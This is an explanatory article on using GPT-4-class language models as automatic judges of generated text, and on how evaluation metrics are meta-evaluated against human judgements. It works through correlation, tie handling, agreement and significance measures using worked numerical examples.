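# GPT-4-class models as automatic judges of generated text, and how evaluation metrics are themselves evaluated

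## What an automatic judge is and what is claimed for GPT-4

Researchers who build translation systems, summarisers and chatbots need to assess the text these systems produce. Human raters remain the standard, but they cost money and take time, so researchers do most day-to-day scoring with a metric, which is any automatic procedure that gives a text a quality score. Since 2023 the metric has often been an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to give a score or verdict on a text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, made the practice popular. The term "GPT-4-class" covers GPT-4 and models of roughly its capability, up to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

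The usual way to check a metric is meta-evaluation. Researchers collect human judgements of a set of texts, treat these "gold labels" as correct, run the metric over the same texts and measure how closely the two agree. They can do this at the system level, averaging over many outputs to judge which of two systems is better, or at the segment level, judging which of several outputs for the same input is better. A metric that does well at one level can do poorly at the other.

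### Families of metric

The oldest metrics count the words or characters that an output shares with a reference, which is a text written by a human. *Automated Multi-Language to English Machine Translation Using Generative Pre-Trained Transformers* (2024) gives an example from a TED talk. The reference is "this is a viking lander photograph of the surface of mars". A GPT model translated the Spanish version as "this is a photograph from the viking lander on the surface of mars", which most readers would accept.

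BLEU, for years the most common metric in machine translation, measures what share of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference. Ten of the output's thirteen single words do, six of its twelve pairs, three of its eleven triples, and one of its ten runs of four ("the surface of mars"). BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four shares:

(10/13 × 6/12 × 3/11 × 1/10)^(1/4) ≈ 0.32

The metric also penalises outputs shorter than the reference, which does not apply here. Most of the drop in score comes from the longer runs of words, which a harmless change of word order breaks up. ROUGE, common in summarisation, instead measures how much of the reference appears in the output. Its ROUGE-L variant is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, which here is nine of the reference's eleven words, or 0.82. chrF compares short runs of characters, so a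 different word ending lowers the score less, and the sentence gets 0.78.

Scoring by overlap can also favor the wrong sentence. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares two adjacent words with the reference and the second shares only "cars". The paper's metric, also called BERTScore, replaces exact matches with comparisons of embeddings, lists of numbers from the language model BERT that represent each word in its context. For each word of the output, BERTScore finds the reference word with the most similar embedding, and the average of these similarities is the precision P. Matching each reference word to the output in the same way gives the recall R, and the final score is F = 2PR/(P + R). "Imported" can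 now count as a match for "foreign", and "photograph" in the Mars sentence is matched even though its position has changed.

Trained metrics learn from past human ratings. COMET-22 turns the source, the output and the reference into embeddings and predicts the score a human rater would give. According to *Is Context Helpful for Chat Translation Evaluation?* (2024), it was trained on ratings from earlier rounds of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and its scores run from 0 to 1. MetricX-25 is built on Google's language model Gemma 3 and predicts an error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. Before COMET existed, Zhang and colleagues had already pointed out that this approach needs costly ratings and may do badly on kinds of text the ratings did not cover. Some trained metrics have a reference-free version, which compares the output with the source alone.

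An LLM judge needs only a prompt, with no training on human ratings. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) introduced one such method, GEMBA. For the Mars sentence, its prompt would name the two languages, quote the Spanish source and the English output, add the reference if there is one, and ask for a number between 0 ("no meaning preserved") and 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). The distinction between LLM judges and trained metrics has since become less clear. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 entries, several of which, including MetricX-25, are language models with further training on human ratings. Another twelve are general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, which the organisers only prompted with a template.

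Raw scores from different families of metrics can't be compared directly. *MMTE* (2024), a study of metaphor in translation, reports average scores for GPT-4o's English-to-Chinese output of 0.26 for BLEU, 0.60 for ROUGE-L and 0.76 for BERTScore. GPT-4o as judge gave the same translations 4.69 out of 5, and human raters using the same criteria gave them 4.17. A BLEU score of 0.26 does not mean that the translations were three-quarters wrong. The half-point gap between GPT-4o and the humans is more informative because both used the same scale, although GPT-4o was judging its own translations. But a judge that scores every translation half a point too high would still rank them correctly, which is why most meta-evaluation compares rankings.

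### Ways to ask an LLM judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three formats for judging. In single-answer grading, the judge receives a question and one answer, and is instructed to write a short explanation and then give a rating from 1 to 10.

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The prompt lists criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Despite the instruction about order, GPT-4 sometimes reverses its verdict when the answers swap places, a fault known as position bias. The cautious remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins both times.

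The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of systems, from 45 for ten systems to 190 for twenty. Scoring each answer on its own requires fewer judgments but can miss small differences between answers. Zheng and colleagues also expected these scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

The third format gives the judge a reference answer to grade against. Zheng and colleagues use a shopping problem whose answer is $280 to show why this helps. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 had reached $280 when given the problem on its own, but as a judge it made an arithmetic error that led to $295 and declared that answer correct. They also had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when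 the prompt told it to work out its own solution first, and to 3 when the prompt contained a reference answer.

When many different answers could be right, a rubric can describe what each score means. *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can work out the social norm that applies around them, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score how closely each agent's stated belief matches the true norm, on a scale from 1 to 7. A 7 means the agent stated the same rule in other words, a 4 means it stated roughly half the rule or tied the right behaviour to the wrong feature, and a 1 means it stated an unrelated rule. The judge gave 70,000 such scores. Thirty-one people checked a sample and generally agreed with the judge, but they saw its rating and reasons beside each example. Agreement is much easier to get this way than when people rate the examples first and compare afterwards.

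### What human raters do

The simplest human data are ratings from 1 to 5 on named criteria, often called Likert ratings. In *MMTE*, for instance, raters scored fluency, intelligibility, fidelity and authenticity separately. Such ratings are easy to collect for translations, summaries and dialogues, but they don't record what the rater found wrong, and one rater may give a 3 where another would give a 4.

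People can also compare answers instead of rating them on a scale. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user puts one question to two anonymous systems and votes for the reply they prefer before seeing the systems' names. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. A vote shows which answer the user liked better, but not whether either was good. Turning votes into a ranking also takes a statistical model, since some systems will have been compared with stronger ones than others.

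Translation researchers have put the most work into their protocols. Direct Assessment, the simplest, asks for one number from 0 to 100, and much of COMET's training data is of this kind. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) asks trained experts to mark every error, assign it a category and call it minor or major. The score follows by arithmetic:

MQM score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

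This produces detailed labels, but Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) report in *Error Span Annotation* that annotating a segment with MQM can cost up to about ten times as much as giving it a single direct score. They also point out that the formula ignores length. A passage with two major errors scores −10, and two copies of it together score −20, though the translation is no worse.

Error Span Annotation (ESA), their alternative, keeps the marking of minor and major errors, drops the error categories, and lets the annotator finish with a score from 0 to 100. In one of their examples, a system translated "entered" in "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for typing something in. Because of German grammar, this one mistake appears in two places, so the annotator marked two spans, which the MQM formula would count as two errors. The annotator gave the translation a score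 of 70.

To test ESA, Kocmi and colleagues reran part of WMT's 2023 English–German evaluation, with twelve systems and a human translation. ESA and a new MQM campaign each put 94.9% of the 78 pairs in the same order as the original MQM campaign. But the original MQM annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new ones marked 0.53. Absolute scores evidently depend a good deal on who marks the errors, even under the same rules.

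In 2025 WMT used ESA for fourteen of its sixteen language pairs and MQM for the other two. For 2026 it moved to a contrastive version of ESA, in which annotators see several translations of a document side by side and still score each from 0 to 100 (WMT, 2026). Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, found that showing three translations at a time worked best. The average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and annotators disagreed less. Two professional translators still differed by an average of 17 points on the same translation.

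### The claim for GPT-4, and the three claims inside it

GPT-4's reputation as a judge dates from a few papers published in 2023. Kocmi and Federmann reported that GEMBA with GPT-4 ranked translation systems more accurately than any metric in WMT's 2022 competition. The G-Eval paper, which describes another GPT-4 scoring method, claimed "better human alignment" in its title. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, about as often as humans agreed with each other. The statement that GPT-4 is a good judge of text combines at least three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

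**GPT-4-class judges beat older metrics.** To show this, researchers have to score the same texts with both and compare the results with the same gold labels. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) does so for Indian languages at the segment level. GPT-4.1's scores had an overall correlation of 0.275 with human judgements, against 0.253 for COMET, 0.229 for BERTScore and 0.217 for chrF. With outliers removed, GPT-4.1 led COMET by only 0.266 to 0.262. On translation alone, a reference-free version of MetricX reached 0.343 and GEMBA 0.331. The result therefore depends heavily on which metric the judge is compared with, since it can beat chrF comfortably and still trail the best trained metric.

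**GPT-4-class judges beat other language models.** Testing this claim requires comparing several models on the same prompt and the same labels, and the results go out of date with each release. Kocmi and Federmann found GPT-4 the best of the GPT versions they tried, which was informative in 2023, but GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), on translation from Pali, found that GEMBA's usefulness depended on the strength of the model behind the prompt. However, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can compete with the large proprietary ones at ranking translation systems.

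The judges in the 2026 studies are mostly newer models. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash with the older Gemini-2.5-Flash, and finds that the newer two produce far fewer ties between good translations. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running and comparing judges, uses the open model Gemma-4-31B-IT for its case study. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek models. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) reports overall agreement with its reference verdicts of 0.60 for Gemini-3.8-Flash, 0.59 for GPT-5.6-Luna and 0.58 for GPT-6-Luna. Those verdicts come from two other language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude-Sonnet-5.5, so the scores measure agreement with those models and only indirectly agreement with people.

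**GPT-4-class judges can replace human raters.** The natural test of this claim is whether the judge agrees with a human rater about as well as another human would, on the same items and for the same purpose. Beating every other metric is not enough, because even the best available metric may be poor. The purpose matters because a judge may be fit for ranking systems but not for marking single answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human experts ranked the competing models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Their agreement on individual answers, corrected for chance, was a more modest 0.635, where 1 would be perfect.

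Agreement among model judges is no substitute for comparing their ratings with human ones. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three language models and three people rate the same legal reasoning on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with each other far more than the people did, but their ratings did not match the human ratings. Some of the low human agreement is an artefact, because nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale, and chance-corrected measures of agreement can be low when ratings vary so little. The mismatch between models and people is still enough reason not to replace human raters with models on that task.

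## How agreement with human judgements is computed

The common measures of agreement are easiest to tell apart when they are computed on the same set of scores. In the invented example below, three systems (A, B and C) each produce one output for each of the same four inputs. A person rates each output from 1 to 5, and a metric scores it from 0 to 100.

| Input | Human: A | Human: B | Human: C | Metric: A | Metric: B | Metric: C |
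|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 84 | 85 | 80 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 70 | 60 | 62 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 39 | 46 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 76 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 70 | 65 | 66 |

On average, the person prefers A to B and B to C. The metric also ranks A first, but it ranks C above B. All three systems do badly on input 3. The metric's scores are low there too, but it gives the highest of the three to C's output, which the person liked least.

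### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Writing h for a human score, m for a metric score and a bar for an average:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

The human averages for A, B and C differ from their mean by +0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the metric's differ from theirs by +3, −2 and −1. Pearson's r is therefore 2/√(0.5 × 14) = 0.76. It doesn't depend on the units or starting point of either scale, so scores that are uniformly too high don't lower it.

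Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. The person ranks the systems 1, 2, 3 and the metric ranks them 1, 3, 2, which gives ρ = 0.50. Kendall's τ is computed from pairs of systems. A pair is concordant if the person and the metric put it in the same order and discordant if they don't. τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Here τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the same order, here 2/3 = 0.67, and is τ on a different scale (τ = 2 × accuracy − 1).

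Spearman and Kendall both ignore the distance between scores. The metric scores B and C one point apart, and getting their order wrong lowers both correlations as much as it would if they were forty points apart. Pearson accounts for distance, but it penalises a metric whose scores rise along a curve, even if every output is in the right order. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, recommend reporting both Pearson and Kendall where both properties matter.

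Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* that WMT's metrics competition used Spearman correlation at the system level until 2013, Pearson from 2014 and pairwise accuracy from 2021. In 2024 the organisers dropped Pearson entirely because people mostly use metrics to rank things and seldom to estimate absolute quality, as Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* A metric's headline numbers from different years are therefore often not comparable.

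### Outliers and small samples

Suppose we add a terrible fourth system, D, to the example. The person gives it an average of 1 and the metric gives it 20. Pearson's r at the system level rises from 0.76 to 0.97, although the metric still ranks B and C in the wrong order. Spearman and Kendall also rise, because D adds three pairs that are easy to order correctly, but only to 0.80 and 0.67.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found the same effect in WMT's 2019 data. Of the 22 English–German systems, two were far worse than the rest. YiSi-2, a metric that compares the output with the source instead of a reference, had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores across all 22 systems, but −0.01 without the two outliers. BLEU fell from 0.97 to 0.81, while ESIM, a trained metric, fell only from 0.99 to 0.93, so the outliers had also obscured a real difference between those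 two metrics. An outlier can also lower a correlation. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave one bad system a very high score, and its correlation was −0.77 with that system and 0.13 without it.

Their remedy is to measure each system's distance from the median human score, in units that the outliers themselves can't stretch:

z = (s − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

They drop any system whose z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example with D, the median human score is 3.25 and the median distance from it is 0.5, so D has a z of about −3.0 and is dropped. The rule uses only human scores. A system that is an outlier only in its metric score should stay in, because it is evidence about the metric.

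Removing systems also makes correlations less stable, and they are very unstable when computed over only a handful of systems. Mathur and colleagues computed them over windows of four German–English systems. BLEU and chrF both had a correlation of 1 with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for the top four, even though the two windows share three systems.

When a study of LLM judges compares only a few models, a high correlation with human ratings can easily arise by chance. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), Han, Shin and colleagues had five language models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations, and people rated a sample of twelve per model. Across the five models, the judge's coherence score had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with human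 ratings of accuracy and 0.67 with human ratings of nuance. The p-values were 0.25 and 0.22, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce correlations at least this strong more than a fifth of the time. The study nevertheless treats coherence as the judge's most useful score for choosing a model. Four of the five models had average coherence scores between 4.994 and 5 on a 5-point scale, so differences of a few thousandths of a point determine most of that ranking.

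Two correlations in the study appear significant. The judge's faithfulness and correctness scores each have a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings of coherence (p = 0.04). But these two scores rank the five models identically, so they count as one result. The reported p-value is also too low. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and 10 of those orders give a positive or negative correlation of at least 0.9 in size, so the exact p-value is 0.08. With five models, only identical or exactly reversed rankings can reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

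### Four ways to group the same scores

So far the example has used only the system averages. There are also three ways to compute a correlation from the twelve individual outputs, and they give very different results.

| Grouping | Scores in each correlation | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| System level | The three system averages | 0.76 |
| By input | The three outputs for one input, then averaged over inputs | 0.49 |
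| By system | The four outputs of one system, then averaged over systems | 0.99 |
| Pooled | All twelve outputs together | 0.95 |

When the outputs are grouped by input, the correlations are 0.98, 0.98, −0.99 and 1.00. The metric orders the outputs well for three inputs and almost exactly backwards for the other. Pooling hides this failure because the inputs differ so much in difficulty. The metric gives scores of around 80 on inputs 1 and 4 and around 40 on input 3, and the person's ratings follow the same pattern. These differences between inputs are much larger than those within each input, so they largely determine the pooled correlation.

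Papers use "segment level" for all three of these groupings, so readers can't tell from the term alone which one a paper used. WMT has mostly grouped by input, but it pooled in 2021 and used all three in 2022. The right grouping depends on the use. Someone choosing the best of several answers to a question needs agreement within inputs, while the pooled figure is relevant to flagging poor outputs across a whole collection for a human to check.

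The pooled figure is a bad guide to whether a metric can compare outputs, though. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) show this in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* using "sentinel" metrics, which other researchers had deliberately built without essential information. One sentinel takes only the source text as input, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. On WMT's 2024 English–German data, its pooled Pearson correlation was 0.262, which put it 13th out of 26 metrics, ahead of BERTScore (0.201) and BLEU (0.149). When the scores were grouped by input, its correlation was zero, as it should be.

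### Ties

People often give two outputs the same score, and the basic formula for Kendall's τ doesn't cover ties. The example has twelve within-input pairs, three for each input. The person scores four of them as ties. Of the other eight, the metric orders six as the person does and two the opposite way. The metric ties only one pair, B and C on input 4, which the person also tied.

The most common variant, τ_b, adjusts the denominator for ties. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs, T_h pairs tied only by the human and T_m tied only by the metric:

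τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m))

On input 1, the person likes A and B equally and C less. The metric also ranks C last and scores A and B one point apart out of a hundred, which is about as close to the human judgement as a metric with fine-grained scores will get. Yet τ_b is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82, because the metric loses credit for that trivial difference. On input 4, it gets no credit for its correct tie, because the formula leaves out pairs that both the person and the metric tie.

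Some variants of Kendall's τ handle ties worse than τ_b does. For much of the 2010s, WMT left out every pair that humans had tied, and in some of those years it also counted a metric's tie on any remaining pair as an error. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six outputs that humans scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, misordering one of the fifteen pairs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, giving different scores to the outputs in six pairs that humans had tied. The two metrics have about the same τ_b, at 0.78 and 0.77, but the second gets a perfect 1 under the WMT variants.

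The treatment of ties matters a lot for LLM judges because a prompted model tends to use a few round numbers. In WMT's 2022 English–German data, GPT-4 with the GEMBA prompt gave equal scores to 69.6% of pairs of translations of the same sentence, compared with 0.7% for the trained metric MetricX and 53% for the human scores. GPT-4's rank among 18 metrics therefore varied widely with the formula, even though its scores and the human labels stayed the same. It ranked first under τ_b, 15th under the WMT variant that counts metric ties as errors, and sixth under the measure that Deutsch and colleagues propose instead.

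A metric can also gain from ties. If it gives every output for an input the same score, the correlation for that input is zero divided by zero, and in practice researchers leave the input out of the average. If the metric in the example had given all three outputs on input 3 a score of 40, its one failure would be left out, and its average Pearson correlation by input would rise from 0.49 to 0.99. Something like this happened in the WMT data, apparently by accident. The metric MaTESe scored higher than MetricX under τ_b (0.281 against 0.270), but its average covered 773 sentences and MetricX's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, MetricX scored 0.296.

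The proposed replacement is a pairwise accuracy that counts a correctly predicted tie as a success:

accuracy = (concordant pairs + pairs tied by both) / all pairs

In the example this is (6 + 1)/12 = 0.58. This measure still unfairly penalises metrics with fine-grained scores, since they almost never produce an exact tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration, which treats any difference between two metric scores below a threshold as a tie. The algorithm tries the differences that occur in the data as thresholds and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

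In the example, the best threshold is 4 points. Differences of 1 and 2 points then count as ties, which corrects three pairs and raises accuracy to 10/12, or 0.83. A threshold of 5 would also turn the correct 4-point difference between A and C on input 1 into a tie, and accuracy would fall to 9/12. Giving all outputs on input 3 the same score no longer helps, because the two real differences there would still be missed and accuracy would stay at 10/12.

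On the English–German data, the best threshold for GPT-4 was 4 points on its 100-point scale, and for GPT-3.5 it was 15. These thresholds don't always carry over to new data. A metric's best threshold on the 2021 Chinese–English translations worked poorly on the 2022 set, probably because human ratings tied for 23% of pairs in the first set and 41% in the second. Deutsch and colleagues accept this limitation. They fit each metric's threshold on the test set itself to compare metrics fairly, and don't recommend it for future use.

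As a baseline, a metric that declares every pair a tie scores 0.534 on the English–German data, because humans judged that share of pairs to be ties. The best of the 18 entries scored 0.605, about seven points higher, so a one-point difference between metrics is about a seventh of that range.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Ties are rare at the system level because averages over many inputs almost never coincide. But two systems can be so close that their order is mostly luck, and a metric's plain pairwise accuracy then rises or falls more or less at random. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues introduced and WMT adopted in 2024, compares how confidently each ordering can be inferred from the human scores and from the metric's scores.

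A p-value from a paired permutation test measures how sure we can be that one system is better than another. To compare A with C, the test either swaps the two systems' scores on each input or leaves them alone. With four inputs, there are 16 ways to do this. The p-value is the share of the 16 in which A's lead over C is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means A is clearly better, a value near 1 means it is clearly worse, and 0.5 means the scores show no clear difference. On the human scores, A beats C by one point on every input, and only the original arrangement gives a lead that large, so p = 1/16. Real test sets have too many arrangements to list, so researchers sample about a thousand at random.

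| Claim | p from human scores | p from metric scores | 1 − difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| A is better than C | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| B is better than C | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

SPA is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two p-values. For N systems, with p_h from the human scores and p_m from the metric:

SPA = 1 − (average of |p_h − p_m| over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of systems)

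In this example, soft pairwise accuracy is 0.77, against 0.67 for plain pairwise accuracy. The metric puts B and C in the wrong order but earns half credit, because neither the human scores nor the metric's scores separate them with much confidence. A metric can also lose credit when its order is correct. If the humans are certain that one system is better and the metric ranks the pair correctly with a p-value of 0.49, it gets about half a point.

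SPA also separates metrics better. Plain accuracy can take only a limited number of values when there are few pairs to compare. In WMT's 2022 English–German competition, the 21 metrics had only 11 distinct accuracies, with five metrics tied on one value, while SPA gave each metric a different score. Of the 210 comparisons between those metrics, 108 were statistically significant with plain accuracy and 163 with SPA. Lavie and colleagues repeated the check on the 2025 data. The ranking of metrics hardly changed, but SPA sorted them into 20 significance groups and plain accuracy into 10.

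The p-values depend on the size of the test set as well as on the systems. As the test set grows, even tiny differences between systems become certain, the p-values approach 0 or 1, and SPA approaches ordinary pairwise accuracy. SPA therefore does not measure quite the same thing on small and large test sets. It should not be expected to reach 1 on either, because the human ordering is partly noise, as *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out for pairwise accuracy.

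### Pairwise Difference Pearson

Tie-calibrated accuracy shares a weakness with Kendall's tau: it counts a tiny difference as much as a huge one. Computing Pearson's r for each input and averaging the results accounts for the size of differences, but each correlation is based on very few outputs. If every translation of a sentence is perfect except for one with a misplaced comma, that comma is the only difference in quality, and the correlation for that sentence depends entirely on it.

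Dilanni and Deutsch propose Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) to avoid both problems. For every pair of outputs for the same input, take the difference between their human scores, d_h, and the difference between their metric scores, d_m. Then compute one Pearson correlation over all of these differences together. Each pair enters in both directions (A minus B and B minus A), so the differences average zero and the formula simplifies to:

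PDP = Σ(d_h × d_m) / √(Σd_h² × Σd_m²)

For the twelve pairs in the example, this is 34/√(8 × 496) = 0.54. Outputs are compared only with others for the same input, so scoring input 3 lower overall because it is hard does not raise the result. The result is a little higher than the 0.49 from averaging by input because the inputs no longer count equally, and the metric's largest differences are on inputs 2 and 4, where it is mostly right.

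Their best evidence for PDP comes from another sentinel, which is given the translation but not the source, so it can detect clumsy wording but can't check whether the meaning is right. On the 2024 English–German data, tie-calibrated accuracy ranked it sixth out of 26, above COMET-22 in 11th, while PDP ranked it 16th. They also treated a second and third round of human annotation as metrics. On the 2023 English–German data, PDP ranked these first and second, but tie-calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth, behind several automatic metrics. It seems unlikely that those metrics are really closer to human judgement than other trained humans are.

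This seems to be because tie-calibrated accuracy responds to how many errors of a given kind there are, and PDP to how serious they are. Like Pearson correlation, PDP is sensitive to outliers, so one very wrong score can distort it. WMT kept tie-calibrated accuracy as its segment-level measure in 2025.

### Agreement on categories

Many LLM judges return a category, such as pass or fail, or a preference for one of two answers. The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which judge and human agree, but two raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

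κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category, and it can be very high. Suppose a human and a judge each fail 5 of 100 answers, but only one of the answers they fail is the same. They agree on 92 of the 100 verdicts. Expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so κ is only 0.16. If passes and fails were equally common, the same 92% agreement would give a κ of 0.84.

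Ties also complicate the calculation. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch work through 100 items that a human and a judge each mark as meeting a criterion, not meeting it, or impossible to assess. The arithmetic is the same when comparing two answers with ties allowed, so the table below uses the labels for that kind of comparison.

| | Judge: first better | Judge: second better | Judge: tie |
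|---|---|---|---|
| Human: first better | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Human: second better | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Human: tie | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If ties count as verdicts, the judge agrees with the human verdict on 60 of the 100 items. Expected agreement is 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365, and κ is (0.60 − 0.365)/(1 − 0.365) = 0.37. If the researcher drops every item that either side called a tie, they agree on 50 of the remaining 70 items, or 71%, and κ rises to 0.42. Agreement rises because the two sides agreed on only 10 of the 30 dropped items, not because the judge changed.

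Dropping ties is legitimate for measuring how well the judge does when both it and the human rater have a clear preference. But it rewards a judge for calling difficult cases ties, so the agreement figure means little without the share of items it covers. Zheng and colleagues follow good practice by reporting GPT-4's agreement on MT-Bench both with and without ties.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, and it copes with items that some of them skipped. It starts from disagreement:

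α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For α, the disagreement expected by chance is calculated from all the ratings pooled together, not from each rater's own distribution of ratings, with a small correction for sample size. On the table above, α is 0.37 with ties and 0.42 without, the same as κ to two decimals. Its main advantage is that researchers can decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. They might treat "first better" against "second better" as a worse disagreement than "first better" against "tie", or a 1 against a 5 as worse than a 4 against a 5. Weighted versions of κ also allow this.

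Rao and Callison-Burch show that on yes-or-no verdicts, Pearson, Spearman, τ_b, phi and the Matthews correlation are always equal, as long as neither the judge nor the human gives the same answer every time. Reporting several of them therefore provides no more evidence than reporting one. Kappa does add information, because it is lower than the others when the judge says yes more or less often than the human does. None of these statistics shows whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than the human, so a reader also needs the full table of verdicts.

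### Testing whether one metric beats another

If one metric's agreement with human judgements is 0.54 and another's is 0.50, the difference may be due only to which texts the researchers used. There are two standard ways to check this.

A bootstrap imitates collecting new data. It draws inputs at random from the test set, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, then recomputes both metrics' agreement with human judgements and the gap between them. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps form a confidence interval, and if it includes zero, the data don't show which metric is better. Both metrics have to be scored on the same draw because they share the texts and tend to make errors on the same ones. When a judge marks ten criteria for each answer, one misreading can spoil several marks. Treating every mark as independent therefore makes the interval too narrow,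 so Rao and Callison-Burch advise resampling whole answers.

A permutation test estimates how large a gap in agreement with human judgements would arise by chance if two metrics were interchangeable. Each round goes through the outputs, swapping the two metrics' scores for each one with probability 1/2, and then recomputes the gap. The metrics must be on a common scale for the swaps to make sense. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the recomputed gap is at least as large as the original.

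WMT compares metrics with a permutation test, but with tie calibration, every shuffle would need its own search for a threshold. As a shortcut, Freitag and colleagues fix each metric's threshold once, mark its ranking of every pair of outputs as right or wrong, and shuffle those marks.

The example is small enough to do this by hand. The metric got 10 of the 12 pairs right. Suppose a second metric got 8 right, and that only the first was right on three pairs and only the second on one. Only those four pairs can affect the gap, and they give 16 equally likely shuffles. In 10 of them the gap is at least two pairs in either direction, so p = 0.63. With so little data, a lead of 83% to 67% is weak evidence that the first metric is better. The shortcut is approximate because it treats the pairs as independent, although many of them share an output.

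WMT then turns these tests into ranks. It goes down the list from the best score, giving every metric rank 1 until it reaches one that differs significantly from at least one metric already in that group. That metric starts rank 2, and so on. Two adjacent metrics can therefore have different ranks without differing significantly from each other, so a gap of one rank doesn't prove that one metric is better.

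### How the choice of measure affects results

To measure how much these choices matter, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, combined the four groupings with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall to get twelve measures. They applied these to 32 metrics on six datasets covering summaries, stories, dialogue, translation and text generated from data. Eighteen of the metrics were GPT judges, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, each with three rating scales and two ways of sampling the answer. On the summarisation dataset SummEval, no two of the twelve measures ranked the metrics identically. Changing the grouping made more difference than changing the coefficient.

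They also used two tests to compare the measures. The first was how small the p-values from a permutation test are, averaged across all pairs of metrics. The second was how similarly a measure ranks the metrics on two random halves of the inputs. Pooled Pearson did best on both tests, and system-level measures did worst, which is unsurprising when a dataset has between 5 and 16 systems.

This supports pooled Pearson less than it appears to, because both tests reward a measure for being stable, and a measure can be stable while capturing the wrong thing. Pooled Pearson also ranked a metric that does not see the translation above BERTScore and BLEU. Differences in difficulty between inputs are large and stable, so a measure that gives metrics credit for detecting them will produce stable rankings too. For a judge that chooses between answers to the same question, grouping by input is better,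 even if the resulting numbers are noisier.

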